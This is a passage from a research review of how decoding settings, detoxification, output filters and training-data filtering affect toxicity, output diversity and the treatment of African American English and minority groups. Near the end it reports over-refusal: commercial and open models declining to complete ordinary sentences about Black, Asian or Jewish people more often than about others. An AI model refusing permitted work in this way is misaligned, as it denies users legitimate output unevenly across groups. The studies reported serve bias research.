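Dhamala and colleagues compared sampling settings on the smallest GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They varied *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, the temperature from 0.4 to 0.9 and *k* from 10 to 2,000. At each value they generated 100 texts per prompt and cut each one to a single sentence. Some prompts were short templates such as "The gay person was known for", which covered eleven groups defined by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. Others were the sentence openings about men and women from BOLD.

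More diverse decoding settings produced more negative text. Trigram entropy correlated above 0.83 with the share of texts with negative regard or sentiment, and above 0.90 on the BOLD prompts. When only *k* changed, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 per cent for Asian people and from 17.4 to 36.3 per cent for Christians. The proportion of words from a list of 4,783 negative terms also rose with *p*, so the regard classifier is not the only evidence for the pattern. At equal entropy, top-k produced somewhat less negative text than the other two methods, but with enough tuning all three reached about the same combinations of quality, diversity and negativity.

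This study varied only the sampling and used no toxicity filter, re-ranker or guided decoding. It shows the kind of candidates a filter would receive at each setting, but not how a filter would change them. The correlation also comes from changing one sampling setting at a time. A higher *p* allows less likely words, which made the text both more varied and more negative. Another way of adding variety might not have the same effect.

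Both groups fared worse at the more diverse settings, and the gap between them narrowed because the better-treated group worsened more. Raising the temperature increased the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard from 15.6 to 28.1 per cent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 per cent for men, which narrowed the gap from 11.0 to 4.8 percentage points. In GPT-Neo, a higher *p* raised the share from 14.2 to 34.9 per cent for Christians and from 37.6 to 45.5 per cent for atheists. Both changes would appear as improvements in a fairness test based only on the difference between groups.

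The favoured group could even change with the decoding setting. GPT-2's texts about Christians had more positive sentiment than those about Muslims at low values of *p*, but the order reversed at about 0.65. For GPT-Neo, the order of Black and white people reversed at a *k* of about 250. Two teams could therefore test the same model at different settings and reach opposite conclusions about which group it disadvantages. Dhamala and colleagues checked ten earlier fairness papers for their decoding settings and could not find them in three.

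A low *p* is also unsafe for some prompts. GPT-2 produced the continuation "prostitute for a year before she was arrested" at *p* = 0.2, and "social worker for several years" at *p* = 0.8. At *p* = 0.2 the system chooses only among the few most likely words, so "prostitute" must have ranked much higher in the real GPT-2 than in the invented example, where it had a probability of 5 per cent. At the same setting, GPT-2 continued "The black man was well-known for" with "his dark skin and his penchant for drugs", and continued the prompt about the white man with "his unselfishness". These are single examples, but they show how a low *p* can keep a stereotype and remove the alternatives.

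Crowdworkers also rated the quality of 150 texts per setting. Dhamala and colleagues concluded that quality was unrelated to negativity, but their figures don't clearly support this. Ten of the twelve correlations they report are negative, and three of the four for temperature are −0.84 or stronger, so better-rated text was often less negative.

*Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation* (Das and Balke, 2022) found nearly the opposite for temperature. Das and Balke tested six models, including the large GPT-2 and three versions of GPT-3, on prompts about Black and white people, again without a filter. For each prompt and setting, they generated 150 texts of 50 tokens. They counted how many texts were toxic according to a classifier they had trained, and how many were strongly negative according to VADER. Both counts fell as the temperature rose. For prompts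 about the reputation of Black people, 19 of the 21 correlations between temperature and toxicity were negative. Das and Balke suggest that a higher temperature adds more neutral words, which compete with the offensive ones.

The experiments showed no relation between *k* and toxicity, and a relation for *p* only at a high temperature. The statistics behind both findings look unreliable, because a correlation of 0.97 is reported as not significant and one of −0.01 as significant, and neither is possible with about eight settings per test. The consistent sign of the temperature results is better evidence than the significance tests.

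When beam search kept more than 20 partial texts, GPT-2's output was more toxic than under any of the sampling settings. Beam search looks for the most probable text, so the most probable continuations of these prompts must often have been offensive. Das and Balke call this the bias likelihood trap, after the likelihood trap that Zhang and colleagues described for text quality.

Both studies could be right if the effect of diversity depends on the likeliest continuations. Let m be the share of negative texts among a prompt's likeliest continuations, a the share among the less likely ones, and s the share of draws that go to the less likely ones. The overall share of negative texts is

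(1 − s)m + sa.

A more diverse setting increases s. If m is 0.10 and a is 0.35, increasing s from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the share of negative texts from 15 to 30 per cent. If m is 0.60 instead, the same change lowers the share from 55 to 40 per cent. The first case resembles the results of Dhamala and colleagues for the better-treated groups, and the second those of Das and Balke.

Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies differ in other ways that could matter. Das and Balke scored longer texts, compared only two racial groups and used a stricter cutoff for negative sentiment. But they found that comparing two methods at one setting each can mislead. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-2 was less toxic with *p* = 0.6 than with *k* = 70, but more toxic than with *k* = 50.

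### Word variety after detoxification

Detoxification experiments usually measure diversity with distinct-n. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list results on RealToxicityPrompts for GPT-2 Large and several methods for detoxifying it. These include guided decoding and two methods that retrain the model: PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Their own method, LTLA, uses a hidden Markov model, and TRACE is a predecessor that makes less use of the text so far.

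| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.385 | 0.254 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 25.6 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 60.0 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 13.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 14.3 |
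| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 21.6 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 29.8 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 29.8 |

The paper's main text reports the fall from 0.254 to 0.015 as a fall in average toxicity, but these full results report it as a fall in toxicity probability.

The methods that lowered toxicity reduced word variety by different amounts. LTLA has the lowest toxicity in the table, and its distinct-2 is only 0.02 below that of plain GPT-2. DPO's toxicity is nearly as low, but its distinct-2 is 0.11 below GPT-2's. FUDGE and PPO also reduce variety, and their perplexity is far below GPT-2's, which means that their text is unusually predictable. Yidou-Weng and colleagues interpret low perplexity combined with low diversity as a sign that a method keeps producing the same few safe continuations. GeDi's perplexity of 60, by contrast, suggests odd wording, which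 can keep distinct-n high even when the text is poor.

The loss of diversity was also small in longer texts. When LTLA generated 1,000 tokens per prompt, maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156 and distinct-2 fell from 0.787 to 0.774. In another test, Qwen2-VL wrote captions for hateful memes, and distinct-2 rose from 0.45 to 0.48 as toxicity fell.

Small differences between the rows of the table deserve little weight. PPLM is more toxic than the unmodified model, and FUDGE has a lower maximum toxicity but a higher toxicity probability. The rows may come from different runs or different versions of Perspective. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran all the methods they compared because Perspective's scores change over time. They used 1,199 especially difficult prompts and a temperature of 0.1. GPT-2 Large alone had an expected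 maximum toxicity of 0.59, which GeDi lowered to 0.30 and DExperts to 0.53. In the older comparison, DExperts did better than GeDi. The low temperature may explain part of the reversal.

Saglam and Kalogerias also propose TIDE, a method that changes the numbers representing the prompt rather than adjusting the next-token probabilities. TIDE makes small random changes to these numbers, generates a continuation for each version and scores it for toxicity. It uses the scores to estimate the direction in which toxicity falls, moves the prompt a short way in that direction and repeats the process until the score drops below 0.5. With GPT-2 Large, this cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 64 to 0.3 per cent, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5. The main results do not include a measure of diversity, and the experiment used a temperature of 0.1, at which repeated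 continuations of one prompt tend to differ little anyway. It therefore does not show how TIDE affects diversity at ordinary settings.

### What distinct-n can show

The differences in distinct-n are easier to judge as counts. If the measure pools 25 continuations of 20 words for each prompt, they contain 475 pairs of neighbouring words. A distinct-2 of 0.87 then means about 413 different pairs, and 0.85 means about 404. LTLA would reduce the number of different pairs by nine or ten per prompt, and DPO by more than 50. DPO's drop is large enough to be good evidence that the model repeats its wording more often.

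Outputs can change substantially even when distinct-n drops only slightly. If a method replaced every continuation about a woman scientist with one about a man, in equally varied wording, distinct-2 would stay the same. A drop is also not always a loss to the user, because toxic texts sometimes contain unusual words, which distinct-n counts as variety.

Variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured both in stories written by a base model and its post-trained versions. The wording score was the number of different n-grams divided by the number expected from random draws. The meaning score was the average distance between the vectors of two stories written for the same prompt. In one post-trained model, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged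 by n-grams alone, the stories would have seemed far more diverse after post-training.

### Vocabulary under best-of-2

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* includes a small test of how re-ranking affects vocabulary. A watermark slightly biases a model's choice of words so that software can recognise the text as machine-written. This can make the answers less truthful or less safe, and the researchers used best-of-*n* with a reward model to counter this. They then compared the type-token ratio (another name for distinct-1) of the best-of-2 answers with that of single watermarked answers.

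| Change with best-of-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| KGW watermark | +3.0% | −3.7% |
| Gumbel watermark | +3.4% | −5.7% |

The paper is right to report no systematic loss, since the results show two rises and two falls, all under 6 per cent. But the test was mild, because choosing the better of two candidates moves the output distribution by at most ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, according to the formula for best-of-*n*. A filter that rejects 18 per cent of texts moves it as much. The limit rises with *n*, so a result for *n* = 2 is weak evidence about systems that rank many candidates.

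The watermark also complicates the result. One explanation the researchers offer is that choosing between two candidates restores words the watermark had suppressed, and unwatermarked text has no such words to restore. The type-token ratio also falls as the amount of text grows, so a reward model that prefers longer answers can lower it even if the vocabulary stays the same.

The type-token ratio pools the answers to all prompts, so it would not show that repeated answers to one prompt had become more alike, which the paper accepts as a necessary effect of selection. It also doesn't measure meaning, viewpoint or dialect. If a reward model always scored one side of a disputed question higher, the other side could disappear from the answers without changing the ratio. To detect this, researchers would have to draw many answers to each prompt at several values of *n* and sort them by the position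 they take.

Re-ranking needs varied candidates. The standard Gumbel watermark makes a model return the same answer every time it receives the same prompt and key, so the researchers had to restore some randomness to generate different candidates for best-of-*n*.

### How much variety post-training leaves

A model without a watermark can have a similar problem if post-training has made its answers alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traces this in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The study covers 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each and draws 16 answers per prompt.

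Two lines of the model family, Think and Instruct, were trained in the same three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Think's example answers came from only two other models, and Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources. Averaged over 15 tasks, Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning in the first stage and kept 38 per cent at the end. Instruct lost 38 per cent in the first stage and another 23 per cent under DPO, and finished with 34 per cent. A third line, trained only with reinforcement learning, kept 93 per cent, but it solved only 50 to 61 per cent of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

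The study also expresses the variety of the 16 answers as an effective number, the number of completely different answers that would have the same spread. This number fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished ones. On school mathematics it was 1.3. These figures may understate the loss, because the researchers sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model.

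A re-ranker that receives 16 answers from such a model is choosing among about two different ones. Little variety is left, but the re-ranker can easily remove it. If 14 of the answers take one position and two take another, a re-ranker whose reward model scores the second position slightly lower will never return it. If a threshold filter wrongly flags the common answer, nearly every draw for that prompt fails, and the system must return a refusal or the least bad candidate.

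Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, less than 10 per cent of the drop in variety remained. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83 per cent remained, so most of the narrowing there was among correct answers.

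This check cannot be done for questions without a correct answer, where some of the steepest losses occurred. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested moral and political topics, Think lost 78 per cent of its variety of meaning in the first stage. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, but the study's methods could not distinguish real differences of viewpoint from mere inconsistency, or identify which perspectives had disappeared.

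Removing a filter would not restore this variety. To test whether the reasoning format caused the loss, the researchers made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, and diversity rose only slightly, on tasks such as story writing. They conclude that the loss lies in the trained model itself and recommend training on example answers from more sources. The experiments used no toxicity filter. They cover one family of fairly small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to large commercial assistants.

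### Choosing a varied set of candidates

Ordinary re-ranking scores each candidate separately, without checking whether two good candidates mean the same thing. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes PoolDPP, which scores whole sets instead. It draws a pool of several hundred candidates and selects, for example, ten that are good individually and different from one another.

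PoolDPP represents each candidate as an arrow. The direction stands for the meaning, which a separate embedding model computes, and the length stands for the quality. The probability of selecting a set is proportional to the squared volume that its arrows span. For two candidates with quality scores κ₁ and κ₂, this is

κ₁κ₂(1 − c²),

where c is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if the two meanings coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. A pair of paraphrases with c = 0.95 gets a factor of about 0.10, and a pair with c = 0.2 gets 0.96. At equal quality, the second pair is therefore about ten times as likely. Even if one of its members had only a fifth of the quality score, it would still be twice as likely as the paraphrases.

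Quality here means the probability p(x) that the language model assigns to the whole text, raised to the power 1/T. A high T makes the quality scores more equal and gives variety more weight. The method has a random version, which samples a set, and a deterministic one, which searches for the best set in the pool. On open-ended prompts, the deterministic version increased variety with almost no loss of quality. At some levels of variety, the random version did worse than a simple alternative that groups the pool into ten clusters and takes the most probable text from each.

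The gain was less clear in mathematics. With ten solutions per problem, ordinary sampling produced at least one correct solution for 92.5 per cent of the problems, and the most diverse setting of the deterministic version did so for 91.5 per cent. But the share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 68 to 50 per cent. A user who sees only one solution, picked at random, is therefore much more likely to get a wrong answer, though someone who can check all ten loses little.

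PoolDPP also cannot return anything that is not in the pool. One test used ambiguous database requests, such as "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office", which can mean employees who work in New York or employees whose managers work there. The pools contained at most 42 per cent of the readings that human annotators had listed, and PoolDPP returned just over half of those. Generating the several hundred texts in a pool also takes far longer than choosing among them.

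The main experiments did not involve toxicity, but PoolDPP would combine easily with a threshold filter. A developer could remove the candidates that fail the filter, select a varied set from the rest and, if the application shows only one answer, pick a member of the set at random. This would not recover candidates that the filter rejects by mistake. The result would also depend on the embedding model, because it determines which texts count as different. If it places the same sentence in two dialects close together, PoolDPP will rarely select both versions.

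## Experiments on text by and about minority groups

A detoxified model can keep its variety of wording on ordinary prompts and still get much worse at writing in one dialect or about one group. Two research teams tested for this in 2021 and found that detoxification damaged text by and about minorities more than other text. Most of their evidence concerns guided decoding and retrained models, with much less on output filters.

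### Perplexity on dialect and identity terms

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to the medium-sized GPT-2. PPLM and GeDi guide the decoding. DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) trains the model further on non-toxic comments to make it less likely to write toxic ones. Filtering, as they call it, is a re-ranker that draws ten continuations and returns the one that PPLM's toxicity classifier scores lowest. All four methods relied on the same large collection of online comments, which annotators had labelled as toxic or not.

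To test dialect, Xu and colleagues paired tweets in African American English with White-Aligned English versions of the same messages, so the two sets differ in dialect but little in content. They also collected 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican". They used Perspective scores to separate harmless tweets from toxic ones, then measured how well each model predicted the tweets, without generating any text.

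Every method tested this way sharply raised perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended. Perplexity also rose on harmless tweets, and it rose more for tweets in AAE or with identity mentions than for tweets in WAE. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. Loss per token therefore rose by 0.74 and 1.46, about twice as much for the tweets with identity mentions.

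Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was already about three times its perplexity on WAE. The ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased ω, which controls GeDi's strength. At that ratio, the model assigned a typical AAE token about 1/400 of the probability it assigned a typical WAE token.

GeDi's default ω of 30 made perplexity almost infinite, so the main perplexity comparison uses an ω of 0.3. Some of the perplexity increase on all tweets probably comes from training the methods on online comments and testing them on Twitter. The WAE tweets control for much of this effect, but AAE tweets may differ from the comments more than WAE tweets do.

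### Crowdworker comparisons

The perplexity results leave out the re-ranker. Xu and colleagues treat its perplexity as equal to plain GPT-2's, because it acts only after the model has produced complete candidates. Re-ranking does change the distribution of texts that users receive, as the formula for best-of-*n* shows, but this test could not measure that change.

Xu and colleagues did include the re-ranker in a comparison by crowdworkers. They used the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets as prompts and generated 30 more tokens for each. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a randomly chosen detoxification method. They picked which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the topic and which better matched the prompt's style.

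All four methods reduced toxicity, although the re-ranker reduced it only slightly, because GPT-2 rarely continued a toxic prompt harmlessly even in ten attempts. Every method except DAPT also made the text less fluent, and more than 80 per cent of the annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant than GPT-2's.

Quality fell further on AAE prompts by all three measures, and relevance fell most. GeDi won the relevance comparison half as often on AAE prompts as on WAE prompts. It continued one AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u", but continued the WAE version with a recognisable sentence.

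Since the crowdworkers always compared two continuations of the same prompt, plain GPT-2's weakness in AAE cannot explain the result. But the sample was small. With four methods chosen at random, 50 prompts per dialect give each method only about a dozen, unless the crowdworkers judged the same prompts several times. The paired prompts also weren't always equally mild. In the printed example, the AAE version contains a spelling of a racial slur where the WAE version has "guy", which is likely to raise a toxicity classifier's score. Xu and colleagues also note that crowdworkers often don't know AAE well, which could have affected their judgements of style and fluency.

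### The labels as a likely cause

Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the training labels. Annotators who are unfamiliar with AAE sometimes mark harmless AAE as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic examples than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. PPLM and GeDi steer away from them, the re-ranker gives them poor scores, and DAPT trains on data with too little of either.

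This explanation fits the finding that four quite different methods, all built on the same labels, had more trouble with AAE. A run with corrected labels would have tested it directly, but the experiment did not include one. Another possibility is that strong steering does the most damage to text a model already predicts badly, and GPT-2 predicted AAE badly even before steering. Results from a larger model suggest that this is not the full explanation.

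### A larger model and filtered training data

Welbl and colleagues used their 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They tested PPLM and the output filter that draws up to four continuations, and they also tried removing toxic documents before training. For this, they scored C4 with Perspective and trained new models only on documents that scored at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cutoffs kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents.

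The table shows the toxicity probability of each version on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05, plus output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
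| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The output filter alone reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter, and it required no retraining of the language model. Adding PPLM to the other two methods did not change these rounded figures, though it slightly lowered the expected maximum toxicity.

Strict filtering of the training data made the model worse overall. The model trained on the smallest set predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of long-range connections in a text, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent. Its loss rose by 0.90 per token on the most toxic documents and by 0.17 on the least toxic ones.

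To see which groups were most affected, Welbl and colleagues measured the rise in loss on Wikipedia sentences from BOLD and on tweets in the two dialects. The standard model predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both, but more for actresses. It also raised the loss more for the minority ethnic groups than for European Americans, and more for AAE than for WAE.

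Of the four ethnic groups, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, even though the standard model had predicted those sentences best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. If detoxification mainly harmed text that a model already handled badly, loss should have risen least for this group. The result fits better with the explanation that the classifiers are biased.

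The standard model already did worse on AAE tweets, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 on WAE tweets (perplexities of about 250 and 120). Part of this gap may come from filtering, because the creators of C4 had already removed every page containing a word from a block list. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted AAE documents in C4 with and without this step. The block list cut the number of AAE documents by 37 per cent, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8 per cent. The loss gaps that Welbl and colleagues report therefore show the effect of a second round of filtering.

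Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters on web pages in both dialects. These filters select training data by language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE pages. The counts are rough because the researchers used another classifier to identify the dialect. When native speakers checked samples of the supposed AAE documents in C4, they found features of AAE in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rap artists. Some documents that did have features of AAE were also poor training material, such as imitations by companies' social media accounts.

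Similar losses affect text about minorities. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they described. The filters removed harmful documents, but they also further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination in the data.

### Human ratings after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues had 49 annotators rate continuations from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per text. The annotators saw hardly any difference in fluency, and on a scale from 0 to 1, comprehensibility and grammar scored 0.97 or 0.98 for every version. Consistency with the topic and style of the prompt varied a little more, with scores of 0.92 for the standard model, 0.93 with the output filter, 0.96 with PPLM and 0.89 with the strictest training filter plus the output filter. The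 researchers discarded PPLM's most repetitive texts before the rating, which raised its consistency score somewhat.

These ratings look much better than those from Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers, but the tests are not equivalent. Welbl and colleagues asked for a separate yes, somewhat or no on each text, and nearly every text received a yes. Forcing people to choose between two texts reveals smaller differences. The fluency ratings also come from RealToxicityPrompts and are not split by dialect, so they would not show a decline on AAE alone.

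The annotators' average toxicity ratings fell together with average Perspective scores across the different versions of the model. After strong detoxification, however, most of the individual texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. One of them advertised lessons in "double bass and a bassoon" and scored 0.95. A description of a Belgian-style beer scored 0.90.

False positives can make up a larger share of flagged texts after detoxification even if the classifier does not get worse. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 400 are toxic, and the classifier flags 300 of these along with 100 harmless ones. One in four flagged texts is then a false positive. If detoxification removes 95 per cent of the toxic texts and the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate as before, the classifier flags about 15 toxic texts and still about 100 harmless ones. Almost nine in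 ten flagged texts are then false positives, and a developer who keeps trying to lower the automatic score is mostly removing harmless text.

Many of the flagged texts were about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the standard model's flagged continuations (those with a score above 0.5), compared with 0.7 per cent of all its continuations. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2 per cent of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent.

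The rise could occur even if the filtered model did not write more about gay people. If 41 of 1,000 flagged texts mention the word, and training removes nine-tenths of the other flagged texts but none of these, their share rises to 30 per cent. Not all of these texts were harmless. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32 per cent to be false positives, 34 per cent toxic and 34 per cent unclear.

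Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in the two dialects as prompts. Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to the output from AAE prompts, both before and after the training data was filtered, but human raters saw no such gap.

| Model | Toxicity probability (Perspective), AAE / WAE | Average human toxicity rating, AAE / WAE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.04 |

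Welbl and colleagues treat the contrast as a warning against relying on automatic scores alone. The warning is reasonable, since Perspective also gives human-written AAE higher scores, but the human ratings are too few to rule out a real gap. If each of a prompt's 25 continuations had the same independent chance of being toxic, the automatic figures of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to toxicity rates of about 5.0 and 3.5 per cent for single texts. The human averages come from only 100 texts per dialect and model, so the difference between the dialects has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, too large for the ratings to reveal a gap of 1.5 points reliably.

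### What the experiments show about output filters

The largest effects in these two studies come from guided decoding and filtered training data, not from output filters. A training filter and an output filter that use the same classifier would make similar mistakes. An output filter leaves the model unchanged, but a model trained on filtered data can lose the ability to understand the kind of text that was removed.

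For output filters, Welbl and colleagues give only upper bounds on the increase in loss per token, and these bounds can be small even when a filter is badly biased. The bounds cover the BOLD sentences but not the tweets. The threshold filters in this calculation let a rejected text through with probability 10⁻⁸.

| Group in the sentence | Best-of-4 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
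| Actors (male) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Actresses | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| European Americans | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Asian Americans | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| African Americans | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The threshold columns can be used to estimate bias in the classifier's rejections. In this calculation, an accepted sentence adds nothing to the loss, and a rejected one adds −ln 10⁻⁸, or 18.4 nats, divided by its length in tokens. If sentences about two groups are about equally long, the ratio of the groups' figures is roughly the ratio of their rejection rates. On that assumption, at a threshold of 0.01, the classifier rejected sentences about Hispanic Americans about 1.4 times as often as sentences about European Americans (0.30 divided by 0.21).

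If the sentences average 25 tokens, an assumption made here for illustration, the filter rejected about 41 per cent of those about Hispanic Americans and 29 per cent of those about European Americans. If a model wrote similar sentences, filtering would multiply the odds of a Hispanic American subject relative to a European American one by 0.83, a moderate loss close to the one in the invented dialect example.

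The loss also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.2, no group's figure exceeds 0.01, so the filter rejected almost nothing. The filter actually used in the toxicity experiments had a very strict threshold of 0.01, but its limit of four draws weakened the effect.

The only direct test of an output filter on AAE in either study is the crowdworker comparison, where re-ranking reduced quality more on AAE prompts than on WAE prompts. Neither study counted how often each group or dialect appeared in the output before and after filtering, so the results support the prediction that a biased classifier reduces a group's share of the output but don't measure the reduction.

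### Later detoxification methods

If biased labels cause the damage, a method that corrects for them should do less damage. *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) tries such a correction by estimating how much each word itself contributes to toxicity. The method hides a word in a sentence, has another model fill the gap with likely alternatives, and measures how far the toxicity score falls. A word's score is its average fall over many sentences. In the paper's example, an insulting sentence about the intelligence of one gender scores 0.92. Replacing the word for the gender lowers the score to 0.88, a contribution of 0.04, while replacing the insult lowers it to 0.05, a contribution of 0.87.

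They then trained GPT-2 and OPT, another open model, to avoid high-scoring words. The loss on BOLD sentences about protected groups rose less than it had for comparable models in Welbl and colleagues' study. This fits the explanation based on labels, but the method also removed much less toxicity. With OPT, toxicity probability fell from 0.237 to 0.120 on non-toxic prompts and stayed at 0.966 on toxic ones. A weak intervention should do little damage to any group, so a fair comparison would need methods that reduce toxicity to the same level.

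*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning and measured the perplexity of its responses to BOLD prompts. Perplexity stayed close to that of the original GPT-2 for every identity category except religion, where it rose from 71 to 95. In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024), detoxification worked about equally well for text about 13 marginalised groups, but a model could achieve this and still mention some of the groups less often.

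### Instruction-tuned models

Few experiments have repeated these tests on instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and usually to refuse some. The closest studies from 2024 to 2026 measure a general preference between dialects, the effects of post-training as a whole, or refusals. They don't compare the same model's output with and without a toxicity filter.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found that training on human preferences created disparities between varieties of English. Such training rewards many qualities, including helpfulness and style, so the disparities can't be attributed to detoxification alone.

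*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 AAE tweets and versions of them in standard English. The researchers split each tweet into a beginning and a continuation. Even after an AAE beginning, all six models gave the standard English continuation a lower perplexity than the AAE one. When the models had to choose a continuation for an AAE beginning, four of the six usually chose the standard English one.

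The perplexity result may partly reflect the data, because another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the standard English versions, and machine-written text may be easier for models to predict than real tweets in any dialect. The choice test was also unstable. After AAE text, Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63 per cent of the time in the main test, but only 43 per cent on a separate set of tweets. Above all, the study did not compare the models with their earlier versions, so the preference could have come from the original training data.

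The models could still continue AAE. The researchers steered them by adding a small vector, pointing from standard English towards AAE, to their internal activations. This raised the share of cases in which the models chose AAE after AAE text by 18 to 24 percentage points. In a blind comparison, three native speakers judged the steered continuation the better match for the dialect 73 per cent of the time and the original 10 per cent of the time.

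One result suggests that safety training could even reduce differences between dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that had its safeguards removed. Accuracy hardly changed, but the uncensored model answered AAE questions in simpler language, with readability scores 11 per cent higher. The researchers conclude that the safeguards may keep the model from adjusting its style to the user's dialect. But the comparison covers only answers to AAE questions, so the uncensored model may have written more simply for everyone.

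Refusals are the nearest equivalent in these models to a filter that blocks an answer. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), where the task was to judge people by their tweets, Llama 3.1 8B refused 42 per cent of African American English prompts and 39 per cent of standard English ones. The refusals usually cited rules against profiling. Two other models hardly ever refused.

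In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the effects of a user's stated identity and dialect separately. They gave 2,219 BOLD prompts to Gemma 3 12B with different introductions. The estimated chance of a refusal was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a white man. An instruction in AAE, with no stated identity, had no such effect.

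Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rate for dialect a "jailbreak", meaning that the wording gets around the model's safeguards, but their counts don't support this for AAE. They counted 630 evasive answers, such as requests for the full prompt, for the stated Black identity, 116 for the AAE instruction, and 95 for the same instruction in standard English. The main difference was between prompts with and without a stated identity. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals cited a rule or flatly declined, and the stated white identity produced the most of these, with 15. Most of the others look more like confusion about an incomplete sentence than the effect of a safety mechanism. The AAE was also artificial, since every AAE prompt used the same invented instruction.

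Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) observed refusals of text about minorities more clearly in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to complete 4,900 sentences about different groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, or 3.4 per cent. The refusal rate was 17.8 per cent for "Black person", 11.8 per cent for "Asian person" and 8.9 per cent for "Jewish person". GPT-5.2 refused none of the Swahili prompts, and Gemini refused none in either language.

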